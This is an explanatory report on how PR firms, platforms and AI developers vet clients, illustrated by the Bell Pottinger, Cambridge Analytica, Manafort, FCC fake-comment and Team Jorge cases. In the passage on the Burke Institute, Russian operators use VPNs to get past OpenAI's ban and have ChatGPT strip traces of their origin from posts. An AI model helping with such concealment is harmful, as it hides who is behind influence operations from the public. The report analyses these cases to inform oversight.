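The British procedure, run by the PRCA, is the most developed. A three-person panel screens each complaint, and an independent investigator gathers the evidence and lets both sides comment on a draft report. The panel then decides from written material whether a breach more likely than not occurred. Removing a company requires two-thirds of the votes cast in the full standards committee. A member normally cannot escape by resigning, and the PRCA always publishes suspensions and removals. It expelled Bell Pottinger in 2017, under an earlier code. However, the PRCA can punish a company's senior people for the company's breaches only if they are members in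 their own right.

Complaining to the AAPC is harder than the table suggests. A complainant must name the provision the consultant broke and supply enough detail for the ethics committee to act on, because the association "is not an investigative body". The target of an anonymous smear would first have to find out which consultant was behind it. The committee works in confidence and can choose whether to publish its decisions.

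The Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) gave up on enforcement after decades of trying. Whitman and Guthrie (2018), in *PRSA & Ethics*, count 232 cases in the first 50 years. The society investigated more than 65 percent of them and imposed 11 formal sanctions. Six of the sanctions came before 1973 and followed court findings, so the society's own investigations led to five in 26 years. Whitman and Guthrie, both senior members, consider most of the allegations groundless and the system unworkable.

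There was probably more misconduct to find. In a survey for the society in 2000, half of the members who replied reported pressure to compromise their ethical standards, compared with a national average of 13 percent, and around 30 percent had observed misconduct. Only a tenth of the membership replied, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Of the respondents, 76 percent supported expelling members who failed to meet the code's standards, but the society chose education instead. As Whitman and Guthrie note, PR is not a licensed profession, so a practitioner who loses membership can keep working.

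### Rules about clients and rules about conduct

These codes mostly cover how members work, with very little on whom they work for. The ICCO charter leaves the choice of client to "the personal opinions of the firm's management", although it also calls on agencies to work with clients who accept the rules of an open society. Under the PRSA code, members should decline clients who urge or require them to break it. Political consultants make a broader pledge not to support anyone who "resorts to practices forbidden by this code". Taken literally, this would bar a consultant from running an honest campaign for a candidate who uses another consultant to run a dishonest one.

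The quarry company would probably pass every test based on who the client is, because it is a lawful business in a democracy with an ordinary planning dispute. But its letters from invented residents would break a conduct rule. The PRSA's examples of improper behaviour include letter-writing campaigns to legislators on behalf of undisclosed interest groups and paying people to pose as volunteers at public hearings.

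Rules about which clients to accept are more useful than rules about conduct when the client is objectionable but each piece of work is harmless. A secret police force, for example, might want only a truthful recruitment brochure. Client rules also take effect before the work begins, whereas a conduct rule requires someone to see what the client is getting. This is fairly easy for an agency because its own staff write the material, and agencies in the WPP group put all work through copy-checking and legal clearance before publication. An AI developer that sells through a reseller may be unable to see what the client is getting.

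Evasion is possible under both kinds of rule. The PRSA gives the example of a member who hands questionable client work to a non-member to avoid the code. The member keeps the client and no longer does the forbidden work personally, but the effect on the audience is the same.

### Do unpopular clients deserve representation?

Some people in the trade would object to much of this vetting on principle. The PRSA lists advocacy first among its professional values and says its members provide "a voice in the marketplace of ideas". On this view, the public judges best when each side can put its case competently. If agencies drop unpopular clients, executives or the employees who protest loudest decide who gets a hearing. The GEO Group lost its agency to this kind of pressure, and a prisoners' charity or a religious minority could as easily lose theirs. A company facing public anger may also turn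 out to have done nothing wrong.

The usual comparison is with lawyers. The International Bar Association (2014) holds as a principle that lawyers should respect a client's freedom to choose who represents them, but this does not oblige lawyers to accept everyone, and in most countries they can turn cases down. Barristers in England and Wales have a stricter "cab-rank rule", under which they must generally take a case within their field if they are available, whatever they think of the client. No PR code has an equivalent rule, and the ICCO charter takes the opposite position.

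Lawyers can also represent almost anyone without doing much damage, because the other side can answer in court and a judge decides what counts as evidence. Under the IBA principles, lawyers must put their client's interests first only as far as their duties to the court and to justice allow. A PR campaign has no judge, and its opponents may have no money for a campaign of their own. PR clients also usually need representation less than legal clients do, since a company without an agency can still issue a statement, while a defendant without a lawyer may go to prison.

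A lawyer also appears openly on behalf of a named client. The comparison therefore gives some support to an oil company or prison operator that wants an agency to argue its case in public, but none to a client who wants to stay hidden. It would be an argument against a rule that excluded customers for their opinions, but not against one that required them to identify themselves to the seller.

The weight the argument deserves also depends on the number of sellers. The GEO Group could look for another PR firm. If the few leading AI developers all turned a customer away, that customer would have fewer alternatives, though it could still run an open-weight model.

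## Why did client vetting fail at Bell Pottinger and Cambridge Analytica?

Tim Bell, who co-founded the London PR firm Bell Pottinger, also liked to compare publicists to lawyers. In a New Yorker profile that REDEF reposted, he presented access to an expensive PR firm as a right as basic as access to a defence lawyer. He said his "personal morals" would stop him from working for someone as cruel as Robert Mugabe, the former dictator of Zimbabwe. His morals did not rule out the Guptas, a rich business family in South Africa, whom Bell Pottinger took on in early 2016. The scandal over their account brought the firm down in September 2017.

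More careful identity checks would have made little difference in either case. Bell Pottinger knew who its client was. Facebook knew the academic whose app gathered the data that Cambridge Analytica used, and it had known of Cambridge Analytica's involvement for more than two years when the scandal broke in 2018.

### The Gupta account

The Guptas were close to South Africa's president, Jacob Zuma, and in business with his son Duduzane. Critics accused them of using these ties to influence cabinet appointments and state contracts, which the family and the president denied. Bell later told the New York Times that at his first meeting with the family, Tony Gupta said he and his brothers wanted to help poor black South Africans and asked for a campaign about economic emancipation. Bell Pottinger responded with a two-page proposal for a "narrative around the existence of economic apartheid",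 which it would work into speeches, news releases and videos.

According to leaked emails reported in the Mail & Guardian's *#GuptaLeaks* (2017), a Bell Pottinger partner sent Duduzane Zuma a briefing note on 19 January 2016 with a fee of £100,000 a month plus expenses. Zuma replied asking for a hard-hitting message about economic emancipation "or whatever it is". The client on paper was Oakbay, the Guptas' holding company.

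Within three weeks, six of the firm's staff were in Johannesburg. The team drafted lines for the leader of the ruling party's youth league to use at a rally. The draft, published by amaBhungane, a South African centre for investigative journalism, cited Oxfam and the economist Thomas Piketty on inequality and ended with a call to "END ECONOMIC APARTHEID". The team also added several paragraphs to a statement in which a military veterans' association defended a Gupta company's purchase of coal mines. Audiences had no sign that Oakbay's publicists had helped with the speech or the statement.

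From around September 2016, the account team spent more and more of its time on the emancipation campaign. The team produced material for a blog and a Twitter account, some of it aimed at wealthy white South Africans and their companies. It sometimes used the phrase "white monopoly capital", an old left-wing term that the Guptas' supporters had turned into a slogan against their critics.

The firm's own channels were small, and the Twitter account peaked at about 1,000 followers. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Bell Pottinger "incited racial hatred" in South Africa* identified dozens of fake accounts that spread the slogan much more widely, but could not establish who had paid for them. This makes it hard to separate Bell Pottinger's effect from that of others pushing the same message.

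Bell Pottinger also lost two clients, the bank Investec and the luxury goods group Richemont, reportedly because of its work for the Guptas. Richemont's chairman, Johann Rupert, had become a symbol of "white monopoly capital", so one client was paying for a campaign that vilified another client's chairman. A routine check for rival clients could easily miss this conflict because it came from the campaign's message, not from the companies' lines of business.

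Bell left the firm in August 2016 and later gave the Gupta account as one of his reasons. One former insider told the Mail & Guardian that others had also wanted to drop the Guptas, but Bell Pottinger kept them as clients until April 2017.

### What the lawyers and the trade body found

As public anger grew, Bell Pottinger hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate. The lawyers reviewed more than 45,000 documents, but one member of the account team declined a second, more detailed interview. Bell Pottinger's *Findings of Herbert Smith Freehills Review* (2017) contains only the lawyers' broad conclusions, because the agency still owed Oakbay confidentiality.

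The lawyers did not think that accepting the campaign was itself a breach of ethical principles. But senior managers had recognised at the outset that the client was controversial and that the campaign touched on race, so the lawyers concluded that they should have exercised "extreme care" and looked closely at what the team was writing. Instead, they set up no formal process for monitoring the account and left most of the work to specialists in corporate communications, although people at the firm broadly accepted that it needed geopolitical expertise. Bell Pottinger had that expertise in-house. Its nine divisions included a geopolitical one, according to the High Court judgment in *Secretary of State for Business, Energy And Industrial Strategy v Geoghegan* (Green, 2021).

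In June 2017 the Democratic Alliance, South Africa's main opposition party, complained to the PRCA, the British trade body to which Bell Pottinger belonged. According to Cox (2017), the PRCA opened a separate investigation on 5 July, and in August its professional practices committee heard evidence from both the party and the firm. The committee unanimously found breaches and recommended expulsion. Bell Pottinger appealed, and the PRCA's board met on 4 September to make its final decision, which took about half an hour (Sudhaman, 2017). The board expelled the firm and barred it from reapplying for at least five years.

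Bell Pottinger broke two clauses of the PRCA's professional charter and two of its lobbying code, Press Gazette reported. One clause required members to take all reasonable care not to cause offence on grounds such as race, and another required them to deal fairly and honestly with the public. *Bell Pottinger booted out of PRCA for breaching ethical principles* (Nevill, 2017) also quotes the committee's view that the campaign needed the "highest level of scrutiny and supervision" from senior management.

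The lawyers and the trade body agreed that management had supervised the campaign badly, but they differed on how innocent the failure was.

| Issue | Lawyers' review | PRCA ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The material | Some was potentially racially divisive and broke ethical principles | The campaign was likely to inflame racial discord and appears to have done so |
| Intent | No finding | The firm's claim that the consequences were unintentional was not plausible |
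| What senior managers knew | No evidence that they knew the details; the account team sometimes misled them, but they missed chances to find out | The chief executive's claim that managers were kept in the dark was unconvincing |

The PRCA's head, Francis Ingham, went further in DW's *PR firm 'inflamed racial discord' in South Africa* (2017), saying the board believed the firm had deliberately set out to stir up racial hatred. The published evidence for this is thinner than the evidence of neglect. The South African news site Daily Maverick, in an article republished as Bizcommunity's *Take that, Bell Pottinger*, accused the lawyers of dating the emancipation campaign too late, since the January emails already discuss it. But the lawyers wrote only that the team spent increasing time on it from September, which is compatible with the emails. The emails do show that the theme of race was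 in the original proposal, so it did not enter the account unnoticed.

If managers did not know what the team was writing, regular checks by a colleague from outside the team would have helped. If they knew and approved, only somebody outside the firm could have stopped the campaign. The chief executive, James Henderson, held about 37 percent of the firm together with his fiancée and had more to lose from a scandal than almost anyone. He resigned, saying that he had played no part in the account but that there were "warning signs that I should have heeded".

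Bell Pottinger failed to supervise the work as it changed. After the review, the firm promised a stronger committee to approve new clients and any substantial new work for existing ones, and spot checks on continuing accounts. Either measure could have caught the problem in the autumn of 2016, when the balance of the work shifted. A spot check would have needed little special access, since the blog and the Twitter account were public. When managers looked at the social media campaign in 2017, they found it "inappropriate and offensive", according to the company statement in Citi Business News' *South Africa*.

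Outside complaints cannot reliably replace this kind of supervision. In 2011, undercover reporters from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism posed as agents of the Uzbek government, which wanted to improve the image of a cotton industry that used forced and child labour. Bell Pottinger executives boasted to them of using "dark arts" on behalf of clients. The PRCA cleared the firm the following year without speaking to the reporters, who complained about this in the Bureau's *PRCA clears Bell Pottinger of exaggeration and improper influence* (2012). In 2017, by contrast, the PRCA heard the complainant in person, and the leaked emails were already in the newspapers.

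Expulsion did not bar Bell Pottinger from trading, and Daily Maverick predicted that the punishment would be more symbolic than practical. The firm went into administration, a form of insolvency, eight days after the board's decision. Clients had started leaving before the ruling, so the expulsion probably sped up a collapse already under way. The British government later tried to have Henderson and two former partners disqualified as company directors, over allegations that all three contested. Polity's *UK case against Bell Pottinger partners involved in Gupta PR campaign dropped* (2023) reports that the Insolvency Service dropped the case as no longer in the public interest, when all three were still working in PR.

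### How the data left Facebook

Cambridge Analytica was the brand name of a group of political consultancies in Britain and the United States. The British companies, whose names began with SCL, belonged mostly to Alexander Nix, the group's chief executive. The family of the American investor Robert Mercer owned most of the US company, as the High Court explained in *Dynamo Recoveries Limited v Alexander Nix*. Press reports usually simplify this by calling SCL the parent company.

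The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spent three years investigating how the group obtained and used personal data. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) traced the Facebook data to Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University who had built a personality quiz app on Facebook. People who took the quiz let the app read their profiles, and Facebook's rules at the time also let it collect data about their friends, unless those friends had changed their privacy settings. About 300,000 people used the app, and Facebook estimated that it collected data on up to 87 million.

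In April 2014, Facebook reduced what apps could learn about users' friends, but gave existing apps a grace period of about a year. On 6 May, Kogan applied to keep his extended access beyond that period, for research. Facebook refused because the request would have broken its terms of service, but it left the app running for the rest of the grace period. On or around 4 June, Kogan's company, Global Science Research, signed a contract to sell the data, or personality predictions based on it, to SCL Elections. The first batches that autumn covered 2.1 million American voters, and the total eventually reached about 30 million.

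Facebook was in much the same position as an AI developer today. It provided a general-purpose service to large numbers of outside businesses and researchers, nearly all of them harmless, who accepted its terms when they signed up. A check on Kogan's identity would have confirmed that he was a university academic. Even asking who was paying him would have achieved little when the app first joined the platform, because he had not yet signed the contract with SCL.

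The best opportunity came in May 2014, when Facebook decided that a request from Kogan broke the rules and refused it, but left his existing access in place. Facebook could have responded to the violation by reviewing what data the app was collecting, what it was for and whether anyone else would receive it. Repeating those questions a month later would have covered the SCL contract, though Kogan could have lied. Facebook could also have cut off the app without asking him anything.

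### A certificate instead of an audit

The Guardian reported in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica was using Facebook data from Kogan's app in an American presidential campaign. Facebook removed the app and told Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data. In early 2016, SCL staff searched their servers by keyword for the data and deleted what they found. Nix did not sign a certificate stating that all of it was gone, including from backups, until April 2017, sixteen months after the Guardian's report.

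Around the time he signed it, according to the ICO, employees were still running scripts to remove more of the data from backup files and linked databases, including one called "kogan_import". Staff later disagreed or were unsure about how well the deletion had worked. ICO investigators later found data that seemed to come from Kogan's company and SCL in various places, including several Gmail accounts. They also found evidence that the data had reached people at two universities and another company.

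Facebook accepted the assurances without checking them. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Senate in April 2018 that the company had considered the case closed once Cambridge Analytica said it had deleted the data, and that this had been a mistake. Facebook hired forensic auditors in March 2018, after a former Cambridge Analytica employee went to the press. They had begun work at Cambridge Analytica's London office when the ICO, which wanted to search the premises itself, asked them to leave.

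An audit in 2016 would very probably have found the leftover databases, since the company's own staff found them a year later. It would have been less likely to find every copy, because auditors can search the servers a company shows them but may not be able to search an employee's private email account. The audit would still have shown Facebook that it could not rely on the company's word. Facebook could then have kept the company off its platform and withheld the targeted advertising that SCL and its contractors bought there.

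### How well the methods worked

Nix's companies advertised an almost scientific ability to influence voters, but the ICO's investigators found no such ability. SCL mostly used free, widely available software and standard techniques. Its models had some success predicting the traits of people whose data was used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. The company apparently exaggerated when it claimed to hold more than 5,000 pieces of information on each of 230 million adult Americans. Some of its staff worried about the gap between such claims and reality.

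This fits with later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which giving an AI model information about its listener made it only slightly more persuasive. But the ICO examined how SCL processed data, not whether its advertisements changed votes, and it could not determine which of Kogan's data had gone into which campaign. Investigators could prove harm only to the privacy of people who had never agreed to this use of their data.

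The ICO also found that SCL had not taken part in the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, beyond some early work on the UK Independence Party's membership data. Many newspapers reported this as clearing the company. Byline Times (2020) objected that the ICO's letter answered only a limited set of questions from a parliamentary committee, and that well-informed critics had never made the allegation it supposedly disproved.

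### What the regulators did

The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the most the law allowed at the time, and prosecuted SCL Elections for ignoring an order, which cost the company £18,000. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order. The FTC alleged that Facebook had not screened app developers before giving them users' data, and that how it punished developers for breaking its rules depended partly on their commercial value to the company.

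The settlement addressed the problem of unchecked promises. App developers must now certify that they follow Facebook's rules and justify their need for particular data, and Facebook must cut off any that do not. Facebook must also monitor developers, including some form of testing at least once a year. An independent assessor examines Facebook's own privacy programme and may not rely mainly on its managers' statements.

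The FTC also acted against the customers. Kogan and Nix accepted orders that restrict how they do business and require them to destroy the data. In December 2019 the FTC found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived quiz takers, who had been told that the app would not collect their names. The company was bankrupt by then, so little of it was left to carry out the order to delete the data and be truthful in future.

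Nix was banned from running a British company for seven years, over a different matter. In a 2018 hidden-camera investigation for Channel 4 News, a reporter posed as the agent of a rich family interested in Sri Lankan politics, and Nix talked about entrapping politicians. The Next Web's *Honey traps and bribery* (2020) lists bribery stings, honey traps and campaigns to discourage voting among the services that the Insolvency Service said his companies had offered. LBC's *Ex-Cambridge Analytica boss banned from being a company director* reports that Nix did not dispute that he had caused or permitted the companies to market "potentially unethical services". The ban was for marketing these services, whether or not the companies had ever provided them.

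At Cambridge Analytica, vetting failed at the acceptance step. Client vetting relies on the seller wanting to refuse some kinds of work, and a firm that advertises honey traps has no reason to turn away a client who wants one. More paperwork about clients would not have changed that. Outsiders posing as customers, as reporters did at both firms, were best placed to notice the problem. A supplier or regulator could test a consultancy or an AI reseller the same way, by placing a suspicious order and checking whether anyone questions it.

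### Known customers

Identity checks alone would not have prevented either failure. Bell Pottinger would have satisfied most of the banking procedure's checks on the Guptas, because it knew the company, the family that owned it and the purpose of the campaign. But it did not compare its later work with what it had agreed to do. Facebook knew Kogan and had rejected one of his plans, but did not then monitor him or end the relationship.

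Once Kogan had copied the data, Facebook could no longer see it or take it back. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers has an advantage over Facebook, because every new request passes through those servers. The developer can examine requests, where its contracts allow, and close the account of a customer whose work has changed. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this advantage and is left with roughly what Facebook had, a set of terms and the user's promise to follow them.

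However, monitoring does not replace knowledge of the customer. Suppose Bell Pottinger had asked a language model to write the youth leader's speech. The developer would have seen a well-known London agency request a few lines on inequality with figures from Oxfam, as a charity or trade union might. To notice a problem, the developer would have had to know that the agency was working for Oakbay and ask why its owners, a family suspected of corruption, were supplying a politician with a speech about poverty.

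## How do clients hide behind front groups and subcontractors?

Bell Pottinger knew it was working for the Guptas, but in other scandals the customer who signed the contract was not the real client. A front group can sign in the real client's place, or a chain of subcontractors can separate the real client from the people who do the work. A firm may then vet its customer thoroughly and still learn nothing about the real client.

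### A non-profit in Brussels

From 2012 to 2014, two Washington firms, Mercury Public Affairs and the Podesta Group, lobbied American officials and journalists for the European Centre for a Modern Ukraine. The Centre was a Brussels non-profit that wanted Ukraine to join the European Union. Paul Manafort, an American consultant to Ukrainian president Viktor Yanukovych, was behind it. Manafort later ran Donald Trump's 2016 election campaign, and the investigation that followed exposed the arrangement.

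According to the charges to which Manafort pleaded guilty (U.S. Department of Justice, 2018), he approached the two firms in February 2012 and sent Yanukovych a progress report on their work on 8 April. The firms' contracts with the Centre date from 18 April, and the Centre was not operating when they began lobbying. Its founder was Ukraine's first vice-prime minister and a member of Yanukovych's Party of Regions. The head of its board, another party member, became foreign minister.

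Lobbying openly for the Ukrainian government would have required the firms to register under FARA, the US law on foreign agents, and Manafort wanted secrecy. The Centre's executive director, Ina Kirsch, therefore certified in writing that no foreign government or party "supervised, directed, controlled, financed, or subsidized" the Centre's activities, in whole or in major part, and promised to tell the firms if this changed. Mercury reproduced her statement when it eventually filed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2017). The Podesta Group had at first been inclined to register under FARA, but it took Kirsch's assurance as grounds for registering under the less demanding law on domestic lobbying instead.

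Some of the firms' employees plainly did not believe it. The head of one firm told his team to think of Ukraine's president as the client. An employee called the Centre a fig leaf and the certificate "a fig leaf on a fig leaf". Manafort and his deputy, Rick Gates, instructed the firms in weekly calls, and more than $2 million in fees came from offshore accounts Manafort controlled. In a letter about the two men, the U.S. Department of Justice (2017) quoted an email from Gates to the firms' leading partners: "Paul met with the big guy yesterday and we have some special requests".

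The certificate gave the firms a document for their records, but searching for the names of the Centre's founder and chairman, or asking about its donors, would have cast doubt on it. VOA quotes the chairman, Kozhara, as saying that businesses and "government structures" gave money as membership fees. In 2016 the Podesta Group's lawyers acknowledged that the funding came from people in Kyiv affiliated with the government and its party. Mercury maintained in 2017 that it had no direct knowledge of where the money came from.

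In a letter to the Podesta Group's lawyer, the U.S. Department of Justice (2017) decided that the certificate made no difference. The lobbying promoted Ukraine's political interests, so the government or the ruling party was its "principal beneficiary" and the firm had to register, regardless of who controlled or financed the Centre. This test works even when a front group hides who controls and finances it, because the firm knows what its own work is for.

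### The law firm and the $12,000 contract

Manafort also arranged for the law firm Skadden to write a report on the trial of Yulia Tymoshenko, Yanukovych's imprisoned rival. He wanted to use it in the United States to defend the prosecution. According to FARA.us, a site run by lawyers who acted for the Podesta Group, Skadden's contract with Ukraine's justice ministry capped the government's payment at $12,000, while a "business person" was to pay an advance of $4 million. Skadden later declared that it had expected most of the money to come from Victor Pinchuk, a Ukrainian businessman. According to ABA Journal's *Skadden to pay over $4.6M, register as Ukraine foreign agent*, the money came from a Cypriot bank account that Manafort controlled.

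Skadden had at best an incomplete answer about who was paying. Its own files also contained a warning sign, since the firm received nearly 390 times the amount in the official contract.

When the Justice Department asked about the work in 2013, Skadden gave it misleading information. The firm had not checked what the lead partner, Gregory Craig, told it about his contacts with the press, and the department relied on the firm's answers when it decided that Skadden did not have to register. Under a January 2019 settlement, Skadden registered late, gave up all $4,657,568 it had received, and agreed to check new work for the direct or indirect involvement of a foreign principal.

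Manafort received prison sentences totalling seven and a half years, partly for separate bank and tax fraud, and Trump pardoned him in December 2020. Gates pleaded guilty and cooperated with prosecutors. KPBS (2019) reported that a jury acquitted Craig of scheming to conceal information from the department. Both lobbying firms registered in April 2017, about three years after the work ended. The Podesta Group, which O'Dwyer's (2017) reported had earned about $1.25 million from the contract, later dissolved.

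Prosecutors also investigated the Podesta Group's chairman, Tony Podesta, and Vin Weber, a former congressman and partner at Mercury. Winter and Kaplan (2019), in *Federal investigation of Tony Podesta, Vin Weber ends without charges*, quote Weber's lawyer as saying his client had acted in good faith and on legal advice. People briefed on the case told them the legal hurdles were too high. Weber resigned from Mercury while under scrutiny but later returned as a partner. The certificate did not excuse the firms from registering, but it may have helped them in the criminal investigation because prosecutors would have had to prove what particular people knew.

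### Eight and a half million fake comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular content, or charging to deliver it faster. The FCC received more than 22 million public comments. Letitia James, New York's Attorney General, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

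About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign by Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast. Fortune (2021) reported that the industry wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal of net neutrality rules. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) puts the campaign's cost at $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per comment. Other fake comments opposed the repeal.

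James described one of the chains without naming every company in it. BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* had already identified them:

1. Broadband for America hired Century Strategies, the consultancy of the political strategist Ralph Reed.
2. Century Strategies worked with Media Bridge, a smaller political consultancy that advertised its skill at "overwhelming government agencies" with comments.
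3. Media Bridge hired LCX Digital, a little-known advertising company in California.
4. LCX was supposed to place online advertisements and collect the names of people who agreed to have a comment submitted for them.

LCX claimed to have signed up more than 1.5 million people, but it had copied about 1.4 million of the names and addresses from a stolen database posted online in 2016. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* reports that most of the others came from records LCX had supplied for an earlier FCC campaign. Other vendors were supposed to recruit people by offering rewards such as gift cards, but nearly all of them also made up the responses.

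Six companies reached settlements, three in 2021 and three in 2023 (Law & Crime, *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*; Insurance Journal, 2023).

| Company | Fake comments to the FCC | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | About 4.8 million | $3.7 million |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 |
| Ifficient | More than 840,000, from vendors it had hired | $85,000 |
| React2Media | About 329,000 | $150,000 |
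| Opt-Intelligence | More than 250,000 | $550,000 |

The payments bear little relation to the number of comments, perhaps partly because several of the companies had also faked responses in other campaigns. Lead ID's payment came to two cents for each false comment to the FCC.

The broadband companies paid no penalty. James found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. She had no evidence that the companies or their lobbying firm had "direct knowledge" of the fraud, so she did not find that they had broken New York law, although she said their conduct raised serious concerns. As with the certificate from Brussels, the party with the most to hide offered an assurance. Reed's lawyer told BuzzFeed News that the vendors had assured Century Strategies they used "extensive data validation".

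Manafort's use of the Ukrainian front group hid the client, while the chain of subcontracted vendors also protected the funders by hiding the method from them. Broadband for America knew whose interests the campaign served, but as far as investigators could establish, it could truthfully say that it did not know how the vendors were getting the names.

It could have found out cheaply by phoning some of the supporters. Even if half of LCX's names had been genuine, the chance that ten people picked at random would all confirm their comments was about one in a thousand. Gary Simrill, a South Carolina legislator, made such a call in 2018 after receiving an email about an energy merger in a close friend's name. The friend had not sent it. An industry group had solicited the emails, and BuzzFeed News traced them to a campaign by Media Bridge and LCX.

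The wording of some FCC comments also showed that they were fake. Jeff Kao, a data scientist, found 1.3 million that software had produced by swapping phrases in a single template. In 2021, Farrell and Schneier warned in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* that AI would make such comments much harder to spot. A language model can write a million comments that do not look alike, but calling the supposed authors would still expose the fakes, because those people did not write them.

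### Team Jorge and the Burke Institute

A supplier could look up the offices, partners and reputations of Mercury and the Podesta Group, but Team Jorge operated under an alias. In February 2023, an international group of journalists coordinated by the French non-profit Forbidden Stories identified "Jorge" as Tal Hanan, an Israeli who sold hacking and disinformation. Hanan told undercover reporters that his team had worked on 33 presidential-level elections, and showed them software that controlled tens of thousands of fake social media profiles. He denied wrongdoing, and his sales claims may be as inflated as Cambridge Analytica's.

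The reporters had posed as consultants for a client in Africa who wanted to delay an election. Hanan, who was also misrepresenting himself, gave them his pitch. A supplier that screened customers by searching for their company name would have had no name to search for, because Team Jorge did not publicly sell its services under that name.

In a more recent case, the campaign promoted the front group itself, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that very likely belonged to people in Russia. The operators used VPNs to get round OpenAI's ban on Russian users. They asked in Russian for social media posts, mostly in English, and told the model to remove any linguistic clues to their origin. Many of the posts promoted the institute, which described itself as an expert community based in Israel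 and published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia.

The institute's website listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to listed experts and found that 34 were copied from other publications, some under the wrong author's name. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that one professor learned she was listed when a reporter called, and that other supposed experts had died before the institute existed. The institute insists that it is a legitimate think tank. Brandt notes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that it names no founder or leader, and that UNICEF has denied being its partner.

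AI played a smaller part in this than some coverage implied. ChatGPT wrote promotional posts and replies and produced logos for Telegram channels, but OpenAI's models did not generate the website's articles. Most posts got few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

The requests still led investigators to the wider operation. A customer who asks in Russian for English posts with no trace of Russian reveals something an identity document might not show. But OpenAI could not determine how the operators were connected to the institute, or to a few people in Israel who appeared to have represented it at conferences. It could see what the accounts were doing and roughly where they were, but did not learn who had ordered the work.

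### Four questions for finding the principal

A seller can get closer to the principal by asking who pays, who approves the text, who benefits and who else is in the chain. Each question has its limits, as a more elaborate version of the invented quarry campaign shows:

1. Five siblings each own 20 percent of Redmoor Holdings, which owns the quarry company.
2. Redmoor gives £40,000 to the Valley Jobs Forum, a new non-profit with no members, whose only director is a retired teacher.
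3. The Forum hires a PR agency to argue for a bigger quarry.
4. The agency pays a freelance writer for letters of support.
5. The writer drafts them with her own account at an AI developer.

The siblings are the principal. If the developer asks who pays, it finds the writer's bank card. The writer can name the agency, and the agency can name the Forum. The Forum is a non-profit with no shareholders, so the agency has to ask who its donors are. If the Forum answers honestly, the agency learns about Redmoor. But a bank's usual search for owners with at least 25 percent would miss all five siblings and record only the person who runs the company. Redmoor could also hide its role by sending the money through someone else's account, so that the agency, like Skadden, saw the wrong payer.

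Finding out who approves the text may reveal more than the accounts do. The teacher officially approves it, but if she forwards the drafts to the quarry's manager, they may come back with corrections about blasting schedules that she could hardly have made herself. Manafort's and Gates's emails and calls similarly showed who was directing the lobbying. Asking who approves the text won't help if the teacher takes the manager's comments by phone and passes them on as her own, or if the siblings trust the agency and never ask to see a draft.

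Asking who benefits from a campaign can suggest a client without any records, but it doesn't prove who ordered the campaign. Anyone who reads a letter in favour of a bigger quarry will think of the quarry's owners, and the Justice Department used similar reasoning about Ukraine. Local hauliers and shopkeepers might also gain from the extension, though, and the teacher may sincerely want the jobs. The question is close to useless for broader subjects. Complaints about data centres and electricity bills, like those in the campaign that OpenAI linked to China, could serve environmental groups, rival energy users or a foreign government.

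Each party has to ask about both the clients and the subcontractors in the chain. The agency needs to know who is behind the Forum, and the Forum needs to know that the agency has hired a writer and what she has promised to deliver. Each party can usually name only its neighbours, so the inquiry stops at the first one that lies, refuses or does not know. In the FCC case, even a complete list of names would not have been enough. Media Bridge knew it had hired LCX, but the list would not have shown that LCX was copying a stolen database.

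The answers are more useful when a seller compares them. A Brussels non-profit whose fees come from offshore accounts should prompt further questions, even if the seller cannot yet name the client behind it. The PR agency in the quarry example could ask how a new group with no members came to have £40,000 and a single cause. The AI developer, however, sees only a freelance writer who pays by card and wants help with some letters, like a great many of its other customers.

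## What do lobbying and foreign-agent registers require?

Several governments require lobbyists and foreign agents to name their clients in a public record, so outsiders don't have to trace the whole chain themselves. Lobbying laws mostly cover people who press a client's case with officials. Foreign-agent laws cover political work for foreign states and, in the United States, for foreign companies and individuals too. FARA, the American law, requires the most paperwork. Since September 2025, a company called Clock Tower X has filed well over a hundred documents under FARA about a campaign for Israel that tries to influence both people and chatbots.

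### Who counts as a foreign agent

Congress passed FARA in 1938 to expose Nazi propaganda. The Act lets people speak for a foreign interest as long as they do so openly. An agent is anyone, paid or unpaid, who acts at the order or request of a foreign principal, or under its direction or control. The definition also covers people who take instructions from a middleman, if a foreign principal supervises, directs, controls or finances the middleman's activities "in whole or in major part". The Brussels non-profit's certificate for its Washington lobbyists followed this wording closely.

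A foreign principal can be a foreign government or political party, a company or other organisation based abroad, or an individual outside the United States. It need not be the party that ultimately benefits, so an advertising group in Frankfurt can be a foreign principal even if it is working for somebody else.

The agent must also do certain kinds of work inside the United States: political activities, publicity or political consulting, raising or handing out money, or representing the principal before federal officials. The official form filed by Clock Tower X (2026) defines political activity as anything a person believes will influence, or intends to influence, officials or "any section of the public" on American policy or on the interests of a foreign government or party. FARA sets no minimum fee or number of hours. Even tourism work can lead a firm to register. Havas Media Group USA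 (2018), for example, filed a form naming Israel's Ministry of Tourism as its foreign principal.

### What agents file and what they can leave out

The filings follow a timetable:

1. The firm registers within ten days of becoming an agent, and before it starts work. One exhibit identifies the foreign principal. Another contains a copy of the contract or, if the agreement was oral, a statement of its terms.
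2. Staff who work on the account file short forms of their own, unless their job is clerical. Among those from Clock Tower X is one for a graphic designer.
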